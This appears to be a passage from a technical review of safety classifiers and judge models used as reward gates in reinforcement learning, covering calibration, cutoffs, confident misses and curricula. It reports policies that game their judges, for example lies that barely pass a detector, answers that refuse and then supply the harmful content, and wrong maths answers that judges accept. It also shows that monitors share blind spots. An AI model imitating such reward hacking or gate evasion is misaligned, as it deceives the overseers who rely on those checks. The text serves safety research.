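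In the same 2026 comparison, *temperature scaling* cut the ECE of a guard that gives only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. The method divides every logit by one constant, fitted on labelled data. It keeps the order of the scores and leaves 0.5 unchanged, but it moves every other cutoff. If the constant is 2, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.80, so a gate at 0.80 on the scaled scores is a gate at 0.94 on the raw ones. A single constant also can't correct the scores in one range without changing those in neighbouring ranges.

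### Why calibration changes as the policy trains

A designer usually checks the gating model's calibration on outputs from the starting policy. The scores stay calibrated if the designer only discards outputs that fail the gate. For example, if 85% of the outputs that score 0.85 are acceptable, that is still true after the designer discards everything below 0.8. Calibration breaks when training favours bad outputs over acceptable ones with the same score.

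The KL formula shows how this can happen. Take a band where 85% of the starting policy's outputs are acceptable and the average score is 0.85. Suppose the unacceptable outputs get a main reward of 2 and the acceptable ones get 1, as in the four-group example. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable outputs by exp(2), or about 7.4. The acceptable share of the band falls from 85% to 43%, even though no output's score has changed. The formula implies that a flat gate would prevent this, but a real policy can still drift under a flat gate. For example, if polite wording raises scores and the policy learns to be polite about everything, the band fills with both polite refusals and polite insults.

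Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared a reward model's judgments with those of a larger model used in place of human judges. They called a response "supported" if every token in it could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data. The two models agreed on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.10% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. These were pairwise comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about scores near a gate's cutoff, but a score that ranks responses barely better than guessing can't be a good probability either.

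Guard models show the same sensitivity to who wrote the text. Liu and colleagues ran them on responses from ten language models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Each update to a policy in training also changes the model that writes the text, though usually less abruptly than switching to another model.

Cutoffs transfer poorly to new data for the same reason. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a small guard model would decide at least 80% of development examples and pass the rest to a reviewer. On three unseen benchmarks, the model decided only 34% to 42% of examples. This version was trained without the paper's extra calibration term, which, according to the paper, helps thresholds transfer. A comparable shift in a reward gate would change how many outputs earn the main reward even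 if the cutoff stayed the same.

### The boundary depends on who wrote the labels

Even a perfectly calibrated model is calibrated to one set of labels. Qwen Team tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on prompts, with its "controversial" label read as unsafe (strict) or as safe (loose), and compared both with a version that had no such label. The scores are F1:

| Version | ToxicChat | Aegis |
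|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66.2 | 90.9 |
| Loose | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| No controversial label | 71.1 | 86.1 |

The same model is about 15 points better under the loose reading on ToxicChat and about 16 points better under the strict one on Aegis. ToxicChat's labels are more permissive and Aegis's are stricter. No single cutoff on the model could suit both, and a designer who tuned one on ToxicChat would have a gate that Aegis's labellers would consider lax. (These figures come from before a final clean-up of the training labels. The released model scores 69.5 and 82.8 on ToxicChat, and 90.8 and 76.3 on Aegis.)

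Reported averages can hide this. Qwen Team reports an average of 89.3 for the released 4B model on seven English prompt benchmarks, but that average uses whichever reading scores higher on each benchmark. Using either reading for all seven gives about 86. Someone training a policy has to choose one reading in advance.

The gap is smaller for responses, which are what a reward gate normally scores. Across seven response benchmarks, the largest difference between the two readings was 6.8 points, and most were about 2 points or less. Qwen Team suggests that labellers disagree more about prompts because some benchmarks accept a borderline question on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others treat the question itself as something to block.

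The mix of training examples also moves the boundary. Compared with training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, doubling the safe ones made Qwen3Guard call some borderline cases safe that it had called unsafe. By Elkan's correction, doubling the safe examples should double the odds of "safe", which would move an output from 0.40 to 0.57, across the nominal boundary. Qwen Team used this effect to find its controversial cases. It trained one model on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, had both label data that neither had seen, and marked the cases where they disagreed.

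Wang and Li, whose OpenGuardrails competes with Qwen3Guard, object that a "controversial" label makes users accept or reject a whole group of cases at once, and they prefer a continuous threshold. They also say Qwen3Guard's probabilities are useless for setting one. Lek and colleagues' ranking results are evidence against the second claim, because they come from sweeping a threshold over such scores. A continuous threshold gives the designer more cutoffs to choose from, but the designer must still decide whose labels to follow.

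### Proxy points

Another way to find where a score stops being trustworthy is to train against it and see when true quality starts to fall. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls the reward value at which this happens the *proxy point*.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured word overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The trusted score was an average of several other measures of text quality and variety. The researchers trained the policy on one reward at a time with no KL penalty and plotted the trusted score against the reward. For both rewards, the trusted score rose and then fell as the reward increased, and the proxy point was the reward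 value where it peaked. When they fitted a surface to both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks, so a proxy point found for one reward may be wrong once a second is added.

The policy was then trained to reach the proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model. With thresholds 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower level. Thresholds 10% higher also gave worse results, because the policy pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The method needs the trusted score, which in practice means paying people to rate outputs during development.

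A proxy point is a ceiling on the policy's *average* score, while a gate's cutoff is a floor on each output's score. If the cutoff is so high that the policy can regularly clear it only by pushing its average score past the proxy point, tightening the gate selects for scoring errors.

The ceiling proved less dependable in later work. Dai, Chen and colleagues used the method as a baseline in 2025, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the larger stand-in judge as the trusted score. The constraint held the reward near its threshold, but the trusted score kept changing. They conclude that the reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. The average reward can stay the same while the outputs change, so a proxy point applies only to the training run in which it was measured. Their own rival method, which penalises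 unsupported tokens during training, raised the trusted score steadily in the same tests. A designer using a gate should therefore keep checking a trusted score during training and not rely on a threshold measured once.

### Training the policy to avoid the boundary

If scores near the cutoff are unreliable, a designer could train the policy to avoid them. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Sarah Ball and Andreas Haupt propose this approach, which they call *Boundary Guidance*, for a model deployed behind a safety filter.

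Their Theorem 1 says why it might work. With scores turned round so that higher means safer, let P(s) be the average value of showing users an output with score s, and B(s) the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that

- P(s) never falls as s rises,
- B(s) never rises as s rises, and
- the cutoff τ is optimal, meaning P(τ) = B(τ).

The value of the whole system at score s is then the larger of P(s) and B(s), and it is lowest at τ. Above the cutoff, P(s) ≥ P(τ) = B(τ) ≥ B(s), so the filter should pass the output, and doing so is worth at least as much as at the cutoff. Below the cutoff, B(s) ≥ B(τ) = P(τ) ≥ P(s), so the filter should block the output, and doing so is again worth at least as much as at the cutoff. The first two assumptions fail if a higher score sometimes means a less safe output, as it does with confident misses.

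The reward they trained on is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness reward and t is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 2. The second term is the same whichever way the score runs. It has a neat reading when the scores are calibrated, both errors cost 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss at score s is then the smaller of s and 1 − s, which equals 0.5 − |s − 0.5|. Maximising the boundary term is the same as minimising the filter's expected errors.

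Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, t was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 97% of answers to jailbreak prompts, up from 87%. GPT-4.1 rated the answers that came out of the filter, and their average harm fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, hardly changed.

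The rise to 97% shows that the classifier became more certain, which is what the reward paid for. It doesn't show that the classifier was right more often. The drop in harm is better evidence, but the ablations make it hard to credit to the boundary term. Each cell gives harm, then helpfulness:

| Model | Before training | u + boundary term | Boundary term only | u only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27, 2.13 | 0.17, 2.26 | 0.01, 1.40 | 0.15, 2.38 |
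| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19, 2.72 | 0.04, 2.75 | 0.03, 2.75 | 0.03, 2.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07, 2.63 | 0.04, 2.66 | 0.01, 2.67 | 0.11, 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14, 2.77 | 0.03, 2.71 | 0.05, 2.80 | 0.05, 2.79 |

At 7 billion parameters, the helpfulness reward alone did as well as the full method. Adding the boundary term produced a clear safety gain only on Gemma. The boundary term alone (guard-only training) did about as well as the full reward on all but the smallest model.

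Other changes mattered more than the reward formula. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, the boundary term alone produced no significant change in the 7B model. With ShieldGemma-2B as the classifier instead of Llama Guard 2, harm fell further but helpfulness dropped by 0.89. When a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the models trained on the boundary term alone, helpfulness fell for all but the largest model. Ball and Haupt ran each training setting once. They also never trained a policy only to avoid the filter, so their experiments don't test their claim that this common approach crowds outputs against the boundary, though the claim is consistent with the lies Cundy and Gleave saw that only just passed.

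A more basic objection is that the boundary term gives clearly safe and clearly unsafe outputs the same reward, 0.5. That makes sense if a filter will stop the unsafe output before anyone reads it. If the model is released without a filter, the boundary term gives the policy no reason to prefer clearly safe outputs to clearly unsafe ones, and u may favor the unsafe ones if a complete answer to a dangerous question looks more helpful than a refusal. The harm scores above don't show whether this happens, because any output the filter blocked was counted as harmless.

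The general form of the reward is the distance between the safety score and the cutoff τ, so a stricter cutoff increases the reward for unsafe outputs relative to safe ones. With a cutoff of 0.9, a perfectly safe output earns 0.1 and a flagrantly unsafe one earns 0.9.

One ablation came close to testing the danger. On prompts that a separate classifier judged unsafe, training rewarded answers for looking more unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. For the 14B model, the filter blocked 305 answers, up from 33, but harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27 and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.52. The filter missed some of the new answers, including one that apologized and then listed illegal online communities and how to join them.

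A designer training a policy to run without a filter could keep only the safe half of the term, rewarding distance above the cutoff and ignoring distance below it. Ball and Haupt don't test that version. Unlike a flat gate, it would reward the policy for moving past the unreliable band, but it would also give the largest rewards to the outputs that the gating model scores as most clearly safe, including any that are actually unsafe.

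## What happens when the gating model is confidently wrong?

A safety margin stops only the false passes that score between the nominal boundary and the cutoff, so it does not stop confident misses like those in the four-group example. With a real gating model, the designer needs to know how many unacceptable outputs the model scores as clearly safe, and whether training makes such outputs more common. Lee and colleagues measured both for Jev.

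### Two thresholds on one judge

According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev takes a record and a list of typed questions and returns probabilities that a program can act on. It writes no text. Lee and colleagues gave Jev a user's prompt and the policy's response, and asked whether the response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". The safety score s is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the response does.

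The setup uses two thresholds. The first, at 0.5 with no safety margin, turns Jev's score s for a response to a harmful prompt into a flat 0/1 reward. The second, at 0.93, applies to Jev's confidence, which is the larger of s and 1 − s. If the confidence is at least 0.93, Jev's verdict stands. If it is lower, the response can go to a second judge, here GPT-4o mini. A harmful response with s above 0.93 is a confident miss, and the second judge never sees it.

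The table gives the reward for a response to a harmful prompt under three of their conditions:

| Score s | 0/1 reward | Probability reward | Probability reward with second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 or 1, as the second judge decides |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 or 1, as the second judge decides |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the first two conditions, the 0.93 threshold had no effect on training. Lee and colleagues used it only to decide which false passes to count as confident misses. The probability reward has no cutoff, so comparing it with the 0/1 reward shows the effect of a gate's jump when the judge stays the same.

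### What Jev missed before training

Lee and colleagues first ran Jev on 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest, a dataset with human safety labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. It did well on the usual measures, though. Its expected calibration error was 0.014, against 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, and it scored a random harmless response above a random harmful one about 95% of the time.

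These results are compatible. Jev was confident about roughly 1,297 responses, and at most 237 of those verdicts could have been flags, so at least 1,060 were passes. Thirty misses are 2.3% to 2.8% of the passes, about the rate expected from a calibrated judge that scores responses at 0.97 or 0.98. Good calibration therefore makes confident misses rare in the test set but doesn't rule them out.

Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, about five of the 267. It also raised the share of responses sent to the second judge from 19.4% to 63%. A reward gate with its cutoff at 0.99 and no second judge would do worse, because it would block every harmless response in that 63%, which is at least 750 responses and more than half of all the harmless ones in the set.

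*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found a similar drawback to a stricter check on mathematics answers. One model answered the problems, and another verified its answers without seeing the correct ones. On hard problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

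### Other judges miss many of the same responses

A second model may miss many of the same harmful responses as Jev. Lee and colleagues let Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard set aside the same share of responses as uncertain, 19.4%. Llama Guard 3 then confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and WildGuard 12.4%. Of the 30 that Jev had missed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the models' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of the 30.

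The overlap extends beyond safety. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three inexpensive language models at grading essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases, or 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors 94.8% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about where the true boundary lies, since the human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 texts that had several ratings.

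Combining judges therefore helped little. Using Jev's verdicts where it was confident and a language model's verdicts elsewhere raised accuracy at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even with the threshold tuned on the test data.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for second opinions. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about which of two answers is correct, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, but Jev had been unsure on most of those 60. Across three benchmarks, Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items, and GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but 2.

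Style also produced confident errors. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs in which one answer was more elaborately written. Among verdicts Jev gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the more elaborate answer was better, and 7.9% were wrong when it was worse. This matters for training because the policy determines the style of its responses. Cruder tricks seem less dangerous. When Lee and colleagues appended opinions, appeals to authority or claims of safety to 801 harmful responses, no more than 1.7% of the "harmful" verdicts flipped, and none of the confident ones did.

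### Choosing a threshold from 100 labels

Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.93 because it was the smallest at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were correct. The accuracy at that threshold was 0.959. With at most 100 verdicts, 0.959 corresponds to two, three or four errors, and in each case one more error would have put the accuracy below 0.95.

The rule also relies on accuracy, but a designer most needs to know what share of harmful responses gets through. Accuracy averages over passes and flags, and most responses in a typical test set are harmless, so accuracy can be high even when the gate misses harmful ones. On the 1,609 responses, Jev's confident verdicts were about 97.7% accurate, but 11.2% of the harmful responses got through.

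Li and colleagues propose a more cautious rule for a similar problem, in which Jev and GPT-6 together should lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. Picking the cheapest threshold that met this target on about 100 labels left a roughly 45% risk that the true loss was larger. Requiring a lower confidence bound to meet the target cut that risk to about 5%. The same approach would make the 95% rule much harder to satisfy, because a designer would need 59 confident verdicts with no errors, or 93 with one, to be 95% sure that such verdicts are at least 95% accurate.

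TypeSafe replaced Jev 1.13.0 with version 1.14.0 during the study, so Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 labelled items, for $0.14, to test the effect of the update. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The weakness was almost unchanged, with 29 confident misses on WildGuardTest instead of 30.

Reapplying the rule, however, would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 items. Lee and colleagues kept 0.93, which still met the rule with an accuracy of 0.973. At 0.86, responses that Jev scored between 0.86 and 0.93 would no longer have gone to the second judge, although Jev had hardly changed.

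They recommend that designers repeat the offline tests after every update to the gating model, change the threshold only if the old one fails, and repeat the training check with the new version. Switching to a different gating model means starting the whole process again. Their rule gave a threshold of 0.99 for WildGuard, but a threshold that suits one gating model may not suit another.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

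Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps to see whether a policy moves towards confident misses. Harmful requests made up 40% of the training prompts. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, and the policy earned a reward for not refusing them. The researchers measured the remaining harm mainly with Qwen3Guard, and also with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Neither model was used in the reward.

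They tracked two quantities:

share = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all harmful responses

amount = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all responses to harmful prompts

The amount equals the share times the overall rate of harmful responses, so the share can rise while the amount falls. In one Llama run with the probability reward, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% in the first 50 steps to 18.1% in steps 150 to 299. The rate of harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% over the same period, so the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts.

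Lee and colleagues call this *concentration*: training removes the harm that the judge can see faster than the harm it can't, so what remains collects among the confident misses. They reserve *escape* for runs in which the amount itself rises. The table compares the start and end of six Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's labels and, in the last two rows, WildGuard as the training judge:

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share passed | Amount passed |
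|---|---|---|---|
| Jev probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev 0/1, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev 0/1, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| WildGuard probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% |

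Under Jev's probability reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, which covered both policies, both versions of Jev and several training settings. The fall was statistically clear in seven of them. Measured by gpt-oss's labels, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

The 0/1 reward raised the amount by 1.5 and 1.7 points, and both increases were statistically clear. Other measures hid the problem. In the second run, the overall rate of harmful responses fell by more than a third while the amount of confidently passed harm nearly doubled. The policy's success rate for attacks in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%. A designer who looked only at those figures would have accepted the reward. (StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, did give a hint, with scores of 0.021 and 0.022 against 0.018 for the original model.)

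### Why the 0/1 reward did worse

A flat gate rewards confident misses as much as any other passing response, so they can become more common even if their share of passing responses stays the same. The probability reward also distinguishes among passing responses. If a harmful answer scores 0.95 and a refusal scores 0.99, the refusal earns slightly more, whereas the two tie under the 0/1 reward. This explanation holds only if most confident misses score slightly lower than refusals. The lies that only just passed Cundy and Gleave's detector behaved that way, but Lee and colleagues don't report the comparison for Jev.

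They point to a different effect, which is that a group of eight responses gives no learning signal when all eight earn the same reward. On Llama, 92% of the groups on harmful prompts were like this under the 0/1 reward, against 70% to 75% under the probability reward. In the remaining groups, rewards also had a much larger spread under the 0/1 reward, about 0.41 against 0.06. But their training divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which should cancel most of the difference in spread, so the missing signal is probably more important.

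Other results make it less certain that the reward's form was the cause. When GPT-4o mini supplied the 0/1 verdicts instead of Jev, the amount also rose in both Llama runs, but the rise was not statistically clear, and it fell in both Qwen runs. Lee and colleagues never trained Qwen on Jev's 0/1 reward. On Llama, the rise under that reward was statistically clear only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, against 1.1 and 1.2 on the rest. Health prompts were about a tenth of the harmful ones, so most of the total rise came from the others. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss detected no significant change on the health prompts.

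### When the judges that check the judge disagree

The WildGuard rows in the table look harmless by Qwen3Guard's labels. The share of passed harm rose enormously, but the amount barely changed and almost all harmful responses disappeared. By gpt-oss's labels, however, the amount of passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the first run, a statistically clear increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the second.

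The difference comes from responses that began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. They account for most of the increase, but Qwen3Guard called only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. The StrongREJECT scores support gpt-oss's judgment, ending at 0.046 and 0.031, above the original model's 0.018. The HarmBench results support the opposite conclusion, with attack success down to 4.0% and 6.3%. No human checked these responses, so it is unclear whether WildGuard's confident misses really increased. Even so, the probability reward's good record with Jev may not carry over to another gating model, and a single reference judge can make the same errors it is supposed to detect in the gating model.

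Human labels also complicate the Jev results. Two annotators read 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe or controversial, and the final label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of them (interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Among the 18 that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe, it was 11.1%. The automatic measurements therefore overstate the level of passed harm seven- to nine-fold.

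The annotators hardly agreed with each other either, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). They never both called the same confident miss harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the blind spot seems to lie along a boundary that people also find unclear.

Qwen3Guard can overstate the level and still get the direction of the change right, but the human check can't confirm that it did, because the check covered only the last 50 steps and no run with the 0/1 reward. If people would also have agreed with about one in nine of Qwen3Guard's labels outside the checked sample, the rise of 1.5 points would shrink to about 0.2. The gate would still have made the policy worse, but by much less than the table shows.

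### Sending uncertain responses to a second judge

The second judge helped only where Jev was unsure. Annotators found nine harmful responses in that range. GPT-4o mini caught seven of them but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model, caught eight and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones.

The annotators found ten harmful responses among Jev's confident passes. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only the same one. Ten responses are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the other evidence that judges share confident errors. They also suggest that sending every response to a better judge would not fix the problem either.

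Adding the second judge during training increased refusals without a clear gain in safety. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the Llama policies refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the time, up from 25.6% and 15.7% with the probability reward alone.

On HarmBench, the probability reward cut attack success on Llama to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other. With results that far apart, two runs per condition can't settle much. The trained policies' answers to ordinary requests also lost to the original model's in most comparisons. Adding a helpfulness score on the benign and ordinary prompts largely fixed this. The Llama policies then won 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons, and attack success was 1.7% and 3.3%. The helpfulness score never applied to harmful prompts, so a dangerous answer could not earn a higher reward by being helpful. Llama 2's safety tag serves the same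 purpose.

### When the policy has no easy safe answer

Jev's probability reward may have worked partly because a policy can always satisfy a safety judge honestly by refusing, an option it lacks in mathematics. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward was a language model judge's calibrated probability that the answer was correct, and the judge never saw the correct answer. Training used no KL penalty.

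With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The policy was able to learn, because rewarding it with the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, with a score of 0.82, a wrong answer that worked through every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

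Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold to pass 80% of correct answers before training. Later in training, most judges passed 76% to 99% of the wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better but still passed 47% and 54%, up from 16% and 22%. For the smaller policy, accepted wrong answers still roughly doubled, even though its training answers were wrong less often by then. A graded reward therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer wrong answers will pass.

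Policies hacked the more accurate judges less deeply. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the correlation between the judge's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones and the final depth of the hacking was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within a family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool. Wang's judges ranked answers correctly 68% to 89% of the time before training. Jev's figure was 95% on safety, which may be another reason its probability reward held up.

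A more capable policy can undo that advantage. Rajput and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and changed only the model that wrote the answers. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter one, whose mistakes were subtler. The tests used mathematics and no reinforcement learning, so the result is only a warning for safety gates. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Lee and colleagues' results for policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters would hold for much larger ones.

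Monitoring through the gating model would not reveal the problem. Rajput and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections to the answers that its verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. They could see the difference only because mathematics problems have an answer key. Safety gates have no answer key, and other judges miss many of the same errors, so people have to do part of the checking by reading the responses that the gate passed with high scores.

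## What happens when the cutoff is tightened or moved during training?

Suppose a policy has trained under a flat 0/1 gate until 95% of its outputs pass, but people who read those outputs reject more of them than the designer can accept. Raising the cutoff is the easiest response because the gating model doesn't have to change. The policy's outputs and their scores stay the same at first, but outputs that score between the old and new cutoffs now earn 0 instead of 1. What happens next depends largely on how many outputs still pass.

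### Groups that carry no learning signal

If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all eight responses in a GRPO group pass or all eight fail, leaving no learning signal, is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

Mixed groups also vary in how strongly they push. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the expected push from a group of n responses towards one of two kinds of answer as (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × d, where h is the probability of that kind and d is the difference in average reward between the two. The formula applies to a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a flat gate, the two kinds are passing and failing, so h is p and d is 1.

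| Pass rate p | Groups of 8 with no signal | Expected push, 7p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 1.75 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.14 |

A moderately tighter cutoff that lowers the pass rate from 0.95 to 0.2 more than triples the push and can restart learning. A much tighter one that lowers the pass rate from 0.95 to 0.02 cuts the push by more than half and can stop learning. The first row is realistic, because Lee and colleagues measured the same share of flat groups, 92%, on harmful prompts under Jev's 0/1 reward.

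The average pass rate can hide prompts whose outputs never pass. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.4 and the other half have a pass rate of 0, the average is 0.2, but 51% of groups carry no signal. Tightening the cutoff slightly can also reduce the pass rate sharply, because outputs can collect just above the current cutoff, as many of the lies did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. The designer can check for this by scoring a sample of current outputs and counting how many clear the proposed cutoff.

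Under the KL formula, the optimal policy depends on the reference model, the current reward and β, so a policy that trains for long enough at a cutoff of 0.8 should end up the same whether or not it first trained at 0.5. Schedules still matter because real training stops early and a policy learns only from outputs that it samples. They also matter if the designer replaces the reference model with the current policy along the way, since the new reference reflects training at the first cutoff.

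### Schedules that tighten in steps

Yang, Qin and colleagues (*MedLoc-R1*, 2026) trained vision-language models to draw a box around a skin lesion, heel bone or thyroid nodule in a medical image. The score for each box is its *intersection over union* (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A box earns a reward of 1 if its IoU reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

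The goal was a cutoff of 0.8. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model reached that IoU on only 1.3% to 3.4% of test images. If training samples passed at those rates, 76% to 90% of groups would carry no signal. Yang and colleagues therefore started at 0.3 and raised the cutoff only when three conditions held over the last 30 training steps:

- enough boxes passed (80% at first, and fewer at higher cutoffs),
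- the pass rate varied little from step to step, and
- the average IoU was at least 0.10 above the cutoff.

The cutoff started at 0.3 and rose in steps of 0.15 while it was below 0.55 and 0.10 after that, giving values of 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. At a pass rate of 80%, about 17% of groups carry no signal, so this rule tightens the cutoff well before learning stalls.

The table gives the percentage of test images on which the trained 3-billion-parameter model reached an IoU of 0.5, and then of 0.8.

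| Training method | Skin lesions | Heel X-rays | Thyroid ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff fixed at 0.5 | 64.7, 18.6 | 66.8, 4.2 | 43.0, 10.9 |
| Three cutoffs, changed by time | 88.9, 64.4 | 67.6, 25.1 | 43.5, 15.6 |
| IoU itself as reward, no cutoff | 92.9, 69.3 | 74.2, 11.5 | 57.2, 21.9 |
| Cutoff raised on performance | 94.5, 76.0 | 94.2, 47.4 | 66.2, 29.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no gate | 90.3, 74.2 | 92.0, 45.2 | 62.4, 28.7 |

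The performance-based schedule beat the time-based one everywhere, by 23 to 27 points at an IoU of 0.5 on the X-rays and ultrasound images. Its comparison with the fixed cutoff is harder to interpret. The fixed cutoff was 0.5, the schedule ended at 0.8, and no run held the cutoff at 0.8 throughout, so the results mix the effect of a stricter final cutoff with the effect of reaching it gradually. A lack of reward signal can't fully explain the poor result at the fixed cutoff. On skin lesions, the untrained model already passed 0.5 on 36% of images, which would leave only about 3% of groups with the same reward for every sample. Plain supervised fine-tuning came within about four points of the performance-based schedule on every measure.

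Tightening too fast did the most damage. On skin lesions, one version raised the cutoff by 0.15 each time the pass rate reached 60% and tolerated more variation. It reached 71.5% at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 95.0% for the full rule. A cautious version with steps of 0.05 reached 87.9%. In another test, constant steps of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 gave 76.3%, 79.6% and 77.1%, so step size alone shows no clear pattern, and the conditions for moving the cutoff probably matter more.

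*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) tightened a limit on response length. A response to a mathematics problem earned 1 if it was correct and fitted a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each problem, the paper's method, CurlTraC, records recent responses and picks the smallest budget, no lower than the final one, at which at least half of them would have earned the reward. If fewer than half are correct regardless of length, it picks a budget that admits all the correct ones. The method needs no extra sampling, because the recorded lengths determine which correct responses would have earned the reward under any budget. The push in the first table is also strongest at a pass rate of one half.

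In the CurlTraC experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on short word problems. The original model used about 140 tokens and got 77% right. When the final token budget applied from the start of training, the model used about 4 tokens and got about 61% right. With CurlTraC, which tightens the budget gradually, it used 3 tokens and got about 73% right. Training with no budget gave 91%, so gradual tightening recovered about 12 of the 30 percentage points lost by applying the final budget from the start.

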